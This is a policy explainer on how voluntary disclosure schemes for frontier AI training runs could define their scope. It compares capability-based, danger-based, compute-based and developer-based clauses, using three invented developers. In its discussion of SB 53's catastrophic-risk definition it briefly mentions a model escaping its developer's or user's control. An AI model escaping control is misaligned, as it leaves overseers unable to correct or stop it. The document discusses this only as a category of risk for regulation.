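# Which AI systems should voluntary disclosure about frontier training runs cover?

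## What developers disclose about training runs, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI models have joined several voluntary schemes, most of them brokered by governments, under which they agree to disclose certain information to outsiders, such as how they assess danger or how they tested a model before release. Some researchers want companies to go further and give notice of a large model before they begin to train it. Every such scheme needs a scope clause, which sets out the systems, training runs or developers it covers. Most schemes aim to cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their time. Before defining that term, a drafter should know what the scheme will ask of the developers it covers, because a definition that suits a one-page notice may be wrong for a full risk assessment.

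### Training runs and training compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of its parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine what output follows from a given input. These numbers start out more or less random. During a training run, software adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the text and other data in its training set. A training run for a frontier model uses thousands of specialised chips. Such a run usually takes two to six months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

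Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute measures the amount of work done, not the speed. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 per cent of that rate, the run uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

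The developer has to plan for every number in that product beforehand, so it can report a run before any model exists. Erben and colleagues describe how the estimate becomes more certain as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, while planning its infrastructure, a developer knows the most compute it could have available. One to three months before, it has a model design and a rough parameter count. About two to six weeks before, it trains small trial versions to see how performance grows with scale. Between a few days and two weeks before, it commits the chips and can estimate the total with high confidence. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice at this last stage (though their summary puts it earlier, at three to four weeks before training), a fuller report when training ends, and another when the model is final. EU lawmakers reasoned similarly in *Recital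 112* of the EU AI Act. Because developers allocate compute up front, they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

It is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that link the compute and data used to train a model to its general performance. But Erben and colleagues point out that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, including the dangerous ones. A developer can therefore state with some confidence how large a run will be, but can only guess whether the resulting model could help someone make a pathogen. They warn that information from this stage may be of limited use for assessing risk. This limitation matters more to a government that wants grounds for approving or stopping a run than to one that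 wants time to prepare.

### Voluntary instruments, legal duties and licences

A voluntary transparency instrument is a code, commitment or reporting scheme under which developers or states that choose to join disclose specified information. A member that breaks its commitments often risks only embarrassment and some loss of goodwill. A legal duty binds developers whether or not they have agreed to it. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Licensing goes further, because an authority decides who may carry on an activity at all. Medical practice and drug manufacture are familiar cases (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024, *AI Model Registries*).

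Disclosure instruments often mix voluntary and binding elements. Developers choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other means. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks and are then legally required to follow them. How voluntary an instrument is therefore depends less on its title than on what happens to a developer that stays out, or that joins and then breaks a promise.

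### The Seoul commitments

The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, bear directly on training runs. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), stresses the promise to publish safety frameworks, but two of the eight numbered commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are more relevant here. Under Commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Under Commitment VII, they are to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal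 benefit", but they should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments".

A trusted recipient here is a body that receives information too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Both commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines by comparison with the most advanced existing models.

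The two commitments ask a company to assess risk before training and to be open about how it does so. Together they imply, but do not state, that some information should reach somebody before the run starts. The companies decide what to share and with whom. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies both the assessment before training and the sharing with governments, so a signatory could disclose nothing about any of its runs and still plausibly claim to have kept its word.

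### Eight things a developer could disclose before a run

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, complains that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. They then had to catch up, and might well overreact. With earlier notice, government testers, cyber agencies and public services could prepare, and outsiders could compare what a company planned with what it later did. Belfield proposes sharing eight kinds of information.

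| Information before the run | What it is good for | Who should receive it, on Belfield's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Testers can keep staff free for the end of training; schools, universities and job centres can prepare | Left open: wide public benefit, but rivals could work out release dates |
| Expected training compute | Shows whether the run will pass a compute threshold; gives a rough idea of capability, energy use and emissions | Left open: rivals could infer cost and performance |
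| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data may point to dangerous biological abilities; shows what the developer does against data that attackers have tampered with | Left open: good data is a competitive asset |
| Expected capability and closeness to risk thresholds | Governments can prepare for a jump in ability or danger | Left open, for the same reasons as compute |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Gives assurance that the developer would notice unexpected abilities | The public, without details that would expose weak points |
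| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Helps assure a government that it knows of the runs on its territory; identifies who answers for them | The public where safe; otherwise full details go to a trusted recipient |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | A government can see where a company needs help against theft or sabotage | The public learns that security is adequate; a trusted recipient learns how |
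| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Shows whether the testing is serious; testers can plan | The public |

The first four items provide most of the description of a run, and a recipient can check them against one another. They are also the four on which Belfield reaches no verdict. For each, he sets out the commercial cost and the public benefit and concludes that someone must weigh them. That is reasonable in a short paper written to start a discussion, but it tells a drafter what to disclose and only partly to whom.

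The UK government's earlier *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices, takes a simpler approach. Under it, developers would share information only with government authorities before and during training, and the public would get a reduced version at deployment. Belfield's list has more about places and dates, while the British one includes evidence from small-scale trials that the full run is acceptably safe, and an overall justification for going ahead. A developer can fill in most of Belfield's items from its project plan, but the British justification requires an argument, and a government that receives one will eventually have to say whether it is convinced.

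### Burden, security and commercial secrecy

Companies may object that disclosure is extra work. Belfield replies that they already have all the information. Nobody starts a computation of this size without knowing when and where it will take place, and companies that keep their other Seoul promises will also have capability forecasts and testing plans. Writing these down would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. The stages that Erben and colleagues describe largely support him on the engineering facts: by the time a developer commits its chips, it has the cluster specifications, the expected efficiency, a range for the duration and a completion date. His reply is weaker for expected capability, because the developer may have a forecast but little reason to trust it. He also assumes that the run is enormous.

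The security objection is that a published notice could help an attacker. Belfield suggests that a company might state publicly that its protection meets its commitments, and tell only its home government which of the research organisation RAND's five security levels it has reached. He is less concerned about disclosing a cluster's location. He argues that clusters are growing so large that outsiders will find them anyway, and satellite images already show on-site gas turbines and links to nearby power plants. He adds that a one-gigawatt cluster would make economic sense only for frontier training, because it would be too big for serving users.

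That last step looks doubtful. Training now relies heavily on the same kind of computation as everyday use, a trend that Erben and colleagues describe, so seeing a huge site reveals little about what is running there or when. A notice giving both the place and the dates would give an attacker information that a satellite image does not. There is a good case for sending the two together to a trusted recipient, even if each seems harmless alone.

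Commercial secrecy is the hardest of the three. Start dates and compute figures could help rivals estimate release dates and costs, and a description of the data may reveal a source they had not thought of. Belfield does not deny this, but he points out that Commitment VII calls for proportion, so commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information. He also mentions the allegation that some companies guard their data because openness would supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. He argues that competition law should not be a problem when a company publishes information or reports it to a government, because the concern is about a few competitors exchanging information in private. The UK government suggests that officials receive the sensitive figures and pass them on to industry only in aggregated or anonymised form.

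Neither settles who does the weighing. Under Commitment VII, it is the company, which bears the whole commercial cost of disclosure and gets little of the benefit. An instrument can remove that decision from the company by specifying in its text who receives each item. It can also delay public disclosure. A start date or a compute figure is most valuable to a rival before the model is released, so a home government could receive both in advance and the public could receive them at release.

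### Practices, models and runs

Developers already disclose a good deal, though little of it concerns training runs. Some of it covers company practices, such as how a developer sets its risk thresholds, who can halt a release, and how it protects its models' parameters. Some covers finished models, whereas disclosure about a run concerns a model that does not exist yet. Companies commonly publish a finished model's test results and known weaknesses in a document called a model card.

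Most existing schemes cover developers' practices or finished models, and advance notice of training runs remains largely a proposal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, all of which include four measures: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce them. The voluntary arrangement that the US government set up in June 2026 gives officials access to models before release but after the training run is over. SB 53 covers a developer from the moment it begins training a large enough model, but the reports that Kodama and Chen list are about safety incidents and risks from the company's internal use of its models, rather than training runs.

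The exceptions come from law. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to McKernon and colleagues, the reports were to cover both planned and ongoing training. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported that his administration planned to enforce the requirement through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over private industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, according to the news report *US to evaluate upcoming models*, told three advisers to draft a plan to suspend or eliminate Biden's AI rules.

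The European Union still requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, without delay and within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces such obligations with fines from 2 August 2026. The notice need only show that the model meets the threshold, which covers perhaps one of Belfield's eight items. It may also come after the run has started. A developer that learns a week before training that its model will pass the threshold, and then takes the full two weeks, will notify the Commission a week into training.

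### Notice as a legal duty, and model registries

In a longer paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025), Belfield (2024) describes how governments might move beyond voluntary notice to a legal duty that expands over time. Companies would first have to tell their government about planned frontier runs. As models became more dangerous, regulators could require a risk assessment beforehand, perhaps as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plant operators submit. Outside assessors might review it. Eventually, regulators might have to approve each run, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would block any run whose risks they could not accept. He would base these requirements on training compute because governments often discover what a model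 can do only after training, when someone may already have stolen or misused it.

McKernon and colleagues propose that each country keep a registry, a central and largely confidential database of frontier models. A developer would enter a model's size, training compute, data, general design, security and test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Developers would have to register a model before public deployment but not before training, so the registry would give no warning of a training run. Those that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover, and business customers would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. Existing registers collect less information. China's, for instance, collects basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of an algorithm's publication.

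The registry's designers argue that it is not a licence because developers would only report facts and would not have to meet any standard. This distinction holds as long as the registrar cannot refuse to register a model. They also deny that a registry is a first step towards excessive regulation, but they list licensing, mandatory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development among the things it could make possible. Belfield explicitly describes how notice could lead to a requirement for approval. A developer invited to give voluntary notice can read both papers and may hesitate for fear of later regulation. A scheme that seeks wide membership would do well to state what recipients may use the information for.

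Whether Belfield's eight-item list is a reasonable request depends on which systems the scope clause covers. Belfield has in mind a handful of companies that carry out frontier runs once or twice a year, and for them the list is a trivial addition to a project that already employs lawyers, security staff and forecasters. The European Commission starts treating models as general-purpose at around 10^23 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the compute threshold in Biden's order and typical of models with about a billion parameters. If everyone who trains at that scale were asked for the same eight items, the work would also fall on small firms that have no security department to describe and no outside testers to name.

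## Choosing which AI systems to cover

The drafter of a disclosure scheme has to decide what the disclosure is for before choosing which systems to cover. Governments may want early warning of a model that could strain their cyber defences. The public may want to hold companies to account for models already in use. Companies or states may want reassurance that their rivals aren't secretly getting ahead.

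Each aim requires a different scope. For early warning, developers need a test they can apply before training. That test can be broad, since a short notice about a harmless run takes little work. Disclosure for public accountability can wait until release, when testers have measured the model and people have begun to depend on it. Rivals need a test that an outsider can check, because neither side will rely on the other's opinion of its own model. A narrow scope is enough for them as long as it includes the largest projects.

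*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, likewise advises policymakers to begin with the threshold that fits their aim. A rule meant to spare start-ups would use head count or revenue, and a rule against misuse would use safety test results. The report turns to practical matters only after that: how early anyone can know the value of the chosen measure, how hard it is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a state department to take much the same considerations into account each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

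Three invented developers, each about to start a training run, will help compare the options. Alder is a large closed laboratory. Its run will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Alder expects the model to beat every released model. It earned $4 billion last year, all from AI, and spends $6 billion a year on AI research. Birch trains efficiently and publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. Its run will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Birch hopes to end up a few months behind the frontier. It earns $80 million a year and spends $300 million on research. Cedar is a biology company with 40 staff and $15 million in revenue. It will use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that proposes new protein and DNA sequences, and expects this model to be better than its last one. In this example, all three finished models could seriously help an attacker, Alder's and Birch's in breaking into computer networks and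 Cedar's in altering a virus.

### The most capable models

The simplest idea is to cover whichever models are the most capable at the time. Several AI companies accepted such a clause in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where their commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out at the time that this left out every model that was only as good as GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too.

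The word "current" can also be read in two ways. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers every later model that beats GPT-4, eventually including Birch. If it shifts as the industry advances, the clause covers only models that beat all earlier ones, and only Alder could qualify.

More companies joined in September 2023, under different wording. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a company's generative models if they are "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". A company can apply this test more easily because it knows its own last model. But the test compares a model only with others from the same company. Cedar's sequence generator qualifies on a literal reading because it improves on the company's previous one. A leading laboratory could release a model slightly weaker than its best, but still stronger than anything its rivals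 sell, without reporting it.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to cover general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to AGORA's copy of the text. This includes a developer whose model only equals the most advanced ones. It is less clear how far down the ranking "the most advanced models" extends, so Birch could argue that its model is covered or that it isn't. Cedar's model is not covered because it is not general-purpose.

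The G7 governments' voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is vaguer still. It offers guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", which it shortens to "advanced AI systems" after the first paragraph and never defines. It lists risks for developers to examine, including help with weapons, offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves, but none of these determines whether the code applies. This vagueness may make the code easier to endorse, and the drafters invite universities, charities and public bodies to do so as well as companies. It also means that nobody can show that a member broke the code by leaving a model out.

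None of these clauses gives a developer a reliable answer before training, though the September version comes closest. Alder can only forecast whether its finished model will beat the rest. If it trains the model from March to August, a rival may release a better one in June. And because the Seoul definition does not limit the comparison to released models, Alder might have to judge its model against one it has never seen.

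The companies in the White House scheme avoided most of this difficulty by promising reports on significant public releases, when a comparison is possible. But they also promised to guard the unreleased parameters of models in scope, so a company still has to decide whether a model is in scope before anyone outside the company has seen it.

A drafter who wants advance notice could instead have the clause cover a run if the developer expects the model to match any model on a published list, which the scheme's secretariat would update every six months. Developers presumably form such an expectation anyway before they commit the money. But that expectation is private, so an outsider can hardly prove that a company expected more than it admitted. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and few concluded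 that they were.

A relative definition is attractive mainly because it does not go out of date. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that fixed numbers end up covering many unremarkable models and missing some dangerous ones. She proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult industry, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. That could work well for disclosure at release, but a developer would still not know before a run begins whether the definition will cover it.

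### Models with dangerous abilities

General capability is only a rough guide to danger. Cedar's model could not write a business letter, yet it might do more harm than a chatbot that ranks first in general capability. A scope clause could instead cover dual-use models, which have civilian uses but could also seriously help an attacker. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats it as one of several overlapping terms for the most advanced systems, similar in meaning to "frontier models" but not synonymous.

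A drafter could adapt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It includes the risk that a model will contribute to a disaster by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who wants to make or release a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A disaster means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law requires developers to assess these risks. As a scope clause, the definition would cover any model capable of any of these acts, whatever its size, and so would cover all three invented developers.

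Thresholds based on risk evaluations come closer to the actual concern than any other option. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test, while checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Bommasani and colleagues call these thresholds promising, but say it is still unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal weight.

Timing is a bigger problem when coverage depends on dangerous properties than when it depends on general capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a chief purpose of regulation at this stage is to help society find out, so it makes little sense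 to require the answers before the rules apply. Worse, a developer that is covered only if it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. That incentive may be stronger in a voluntary scheme because nobody can order the tests.

The danger can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks the non-public data useful for making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has that data. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could be a serious threat.

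Drafters who set out to cover dangerous models therefore tend to define coverage by size. Biden's order named the class for its dual use but based the reporting duty on training compute. In a framework proposed to governments in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes covered models as those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but defines coverage by compute and money. It adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

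Dangerous ability works better as a second step. A scheme can use another test to decide which developers must evaluate their models, then require fuller disclosure if an evaluation finds a dangerous ability. Developers have less incentive to avoid looking if they have already promised to run the evaluations. This would not help with Cedar, which no test based on size would select.

### A core category with one plain test

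A core category is a deliberately small group of systems, defined by one simple test, that all parties can accept as covered. Parties can agree on one without agreeing that all other systems are safe. The obvious test is a compute threshold, such as the one in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The count includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes.

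Lawmakers have found this definition easy to copy. According to Maldonado, New York and Illinois have adopted California's language, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives matches it. The definition is also practical. SB 53 applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing, so a developer can tell before training whether it is covered. Calculating that amount is simpler than debating what a system is capable of. Data centre operators also know roughly how much computing their facilities have done, which gives outsiders a way to check a developer's figure.

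These qualities matter most between rivals. Two companies or governments that distrust each other will not agree on whose model is "more powerful", and may not want to reveal what their models can do, but they can agree on a numerical threshold without revealing anything. Each also mainly fears the other's biggest projects, which are the ones such a threshold covers.

But the category leaves out risky systems below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, the smaller version of a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Part of such a model's ability comes from the computing it does while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A developer can also train a small model on the output of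 a large one (distillation) and get much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. Birch's run will use less than a third of the compute at California's line, so the company could release a model that gives serious help to hackers without entering the category.

California's legislators acknowledged this in a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require further legislation. A voluntary scheme can do the same by stating that excluding a model does not mean it has been judged safe, and by setting a date to reconsider the threshold. Otherwise, a company just below the threshold may start to describe its model as exempt, which would wrongly imply that somebody had examined it.

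Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and suggest it as a simple first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look. A core category defined by compute fits that advice if it triggers only a notice that a run is about to start. It goes against the advice if it triggers a full risk assessment, because developers would then have to do months of work on the basis of a crude measure.

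### Two levels of disclosure

A drafter who is reluctant to leave Birch out altogether can require some disclosure from many developers and much more from a few. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of general-purpose models. The safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

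EU lawmakers defined systemic risk in terms of capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, much as in the Seoul definition. To make the definition workable, they presumed that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Models below that threshold can also qualify. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Commission may consider other evidence, such as test results or a user base of at least 10,000 registered businesses, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that don't meet the numerical criteria.

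The upper level requires signatories to write a safety framework, notify the EU's AI Office of it, and assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. For risks that they sort into tiers of severity, they also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This provides some early warning, but about the company's future models in general rather than a particular training run.

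It is doubtful that the upper level will stay small. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that the 10^25 line might soon no longer identify the most advanced models, since estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the line, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, consider tests other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Otherwise, a chapter written for a dozen large companies could apply to many smaller ones. The drafters did let small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways, including exemptions from some reporting.

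SB 53 also has two levels, both above 10^26 FLOP. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The short report covers the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but not the model's dangers. Only a "large" frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The lighter level takes a developer perhaps an afternoon, and readers learn almost nothing from it about whether the model is safe.

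A lower level could do more for training runs. It might require only two of the eight items on Belfield's list, the expected dates and the expected compute, while the upper level would require all eight. A government would learn that Birch exists and is training something sizeable, and could ask questions if the result turned out better than expected. A mistake about the upper boundary would do less harm, because a developer just below it would still have filed something. The drawback is having to define and defend a second boundary, which must also exclude the thousands of researchers and small firms that don't need to report.

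### Tests that look at the developer

The options so far all classify models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with companies. Their sample clause covers any person or organisation that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on research and development of general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Proponents of covering developers, rather than only models, compare AI with medicines and finance. A drug that has left the factory does not normally become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators can examine each product. A bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight through bad management, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. Frontier AI, they argue, is more like banking, because a developer may fail to protect a valuable algorithm, overlook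 a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Disclosure that covers only models might not reveal these problems, since none of them is a property of a model.

Their other main argument concerns what counts as a new model, since developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing ones. If every new model triggers a disclosure, somebody has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Disclosure would not depend on that judgement if a covered company instead reported at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and in between whenever it made a decision likely to produce a large gain in capability.

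That argument is stronger for disclosure about company practices than for notice of training runs. A developer-based test settles who reports, but Alder may run hundreds of experiments a month, and the scheme still needs a rule for which of them count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of reporting major decisions nearly provides one, but the company would have to judge which decisions are major. A test that uses company size to decide who takes part and compute to decide which runs they report leaves less to judgement.

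California and New York both combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP and that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two figures, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

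The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Legislators had chosen a spending test because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue test and dropped the provision on distilled models. Companies can now follow one definition in both states, but New York gave up two provisions aimed at weaknesses that California's clause still has.

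If Alder were a year old, with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet, it could train the most powerful model in the world and, because it had no revenue, California would require only the light disclosures. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover Alder from the start because it counts what a company spends.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend "more than $1 billion per year on AI research and development". A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested possible cutoffs of around $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The fivefold increase in the revenue cutoff leaves more mid-sized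 developers out. The framework would apply to Anthropic, so it is not an attempt to escape regulation, although a company that is already covered has less to lose from low thresholds.

Anthropic's test would also cover the young version of Alder, but it is harder to check. Gross revenue appears in a company's accounts, but to calculate "AI-derived" revenue, someone has to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income is due to AI. A conglomerate's spending on AI research may not be reported separately either. This hardly matters for a scheme between parties that trust each other, but rivals would do better with a cruder number.

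Companies might also divide their spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. A voluntary scheme can't rely on courts to do this, so it should copy California's reference to affiliates into its own text.

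Small companies with dangerous models are harder to cover. Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic tests of company size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. By head count, even OpenAI and Anthropic might look small, while a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI would look important. Spending on AI research is a better measure than head count or total revenue, and a compute condition excludes the manufacturer, but neither solves the problem of small companies with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the leading companies may no longer be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for the other companies.

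### Three developers under each clause

The table applies each clause as written, and assumes that each developer has joined the scheme in question.

| Scope clause | Alder (large closed laboratory) | Birch (efficient, open-weight) | Cedar (small biology company) | Can the developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023: above the industry frontier | Yes, if its forecast is right | Only if "current" means July 2023 | No | Only by forecast |
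| White House, September 2023: above the company's own best model | Yes | Yes, if it improves on its last model | Yes, on a literal reading | Usually |
| Seoul, 2024: matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes, if its forecast is right | Arguable | No | Only by forecast |
| Hiroshima code: "most advanced AI systems" | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No clear test |
| Dual-use: dangerous ability | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested | No |
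| Core category: above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice: two levels | Both levels | Both levels, unless it rebuts the presumption | Neither | Mostly |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion on AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million revenue for full duties | Full duties | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion on AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes |

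Every row covers Alder, so a drafter concerned only with the largest laboratories can choose the clause that is easiest to apply and check. The choice matters for Birch, which is at three times the compute threshold that the EU and Anthropic share. The EU covers Birch, but Anthropic's framework excludes it, only because Birch falls short of the framework's financial condition. That exclusion is defensible if the duties are expensive, as they are in Anthropic's framework, which includes independent evaluation and a risk report every six months. It is much harder to defend if a developer only has to send a government two dates and a number. For early warning, a compute threshold near the EU's level with no financial condition would serve better, provided that the notice stays short.

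For reassurance between rivals, the 10^26 threshold works well enough without Birch, at least until efficient developers start to overtake the large ones. For public accountability, the best fit among these clauses is a test that combines compute with revenue or spending, together with a promise to disclose more if evaluations find a dangerous ability. The companies this test selects have the staff to answer detailed questions, and many are among those with the most users.

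Cedar is clearly covered only by clauses based on dangerous ability and, through an accident of wording, by the September 2023 text. Lowering a general compute threshold far enough to cover Cedar would also cover a great many harmless models. A drafter worried about biological risks would do better to write a separate clause for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company like Cedar can tell from its training data, before the run begins, whether that clause applies.

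## Setting a compute threshold and keeping it current

A compute threshold is the most common test that Alder, Birch and Cedar can apply before training. The drafter of a scope clause needs to set the number, the rules for counting compute, and a way to change the number later. Without counting rules, two developers can count the same run differently. The number may also need to change because one that covers only a few giant projects this year may cover dozens of ordinary ones three years later.

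### Why compute usually comes first

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares training compute with other measures a regulator might use, including risk estimates and capability tests. Those two are better guides to danger, but compute has practical advantages for defining a core category because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. It is also hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model do badly on a benchmark without making it less useful, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model.

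A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because they can't afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run costs about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and experiments. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which a university department could afford. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. The amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, and if that continues, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost only about $10 million by 2030.

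### Estimating the compute for a run

For a language model, a developer can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes during training, and N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. For each token, the chips multiply each active parameter by another number and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. The formula ignores some smaller computations, such as comparisons between the tokens of a long text, but it is usually close enough for a large model.

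For a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, C is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, used parameter and token counts to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of about this size.

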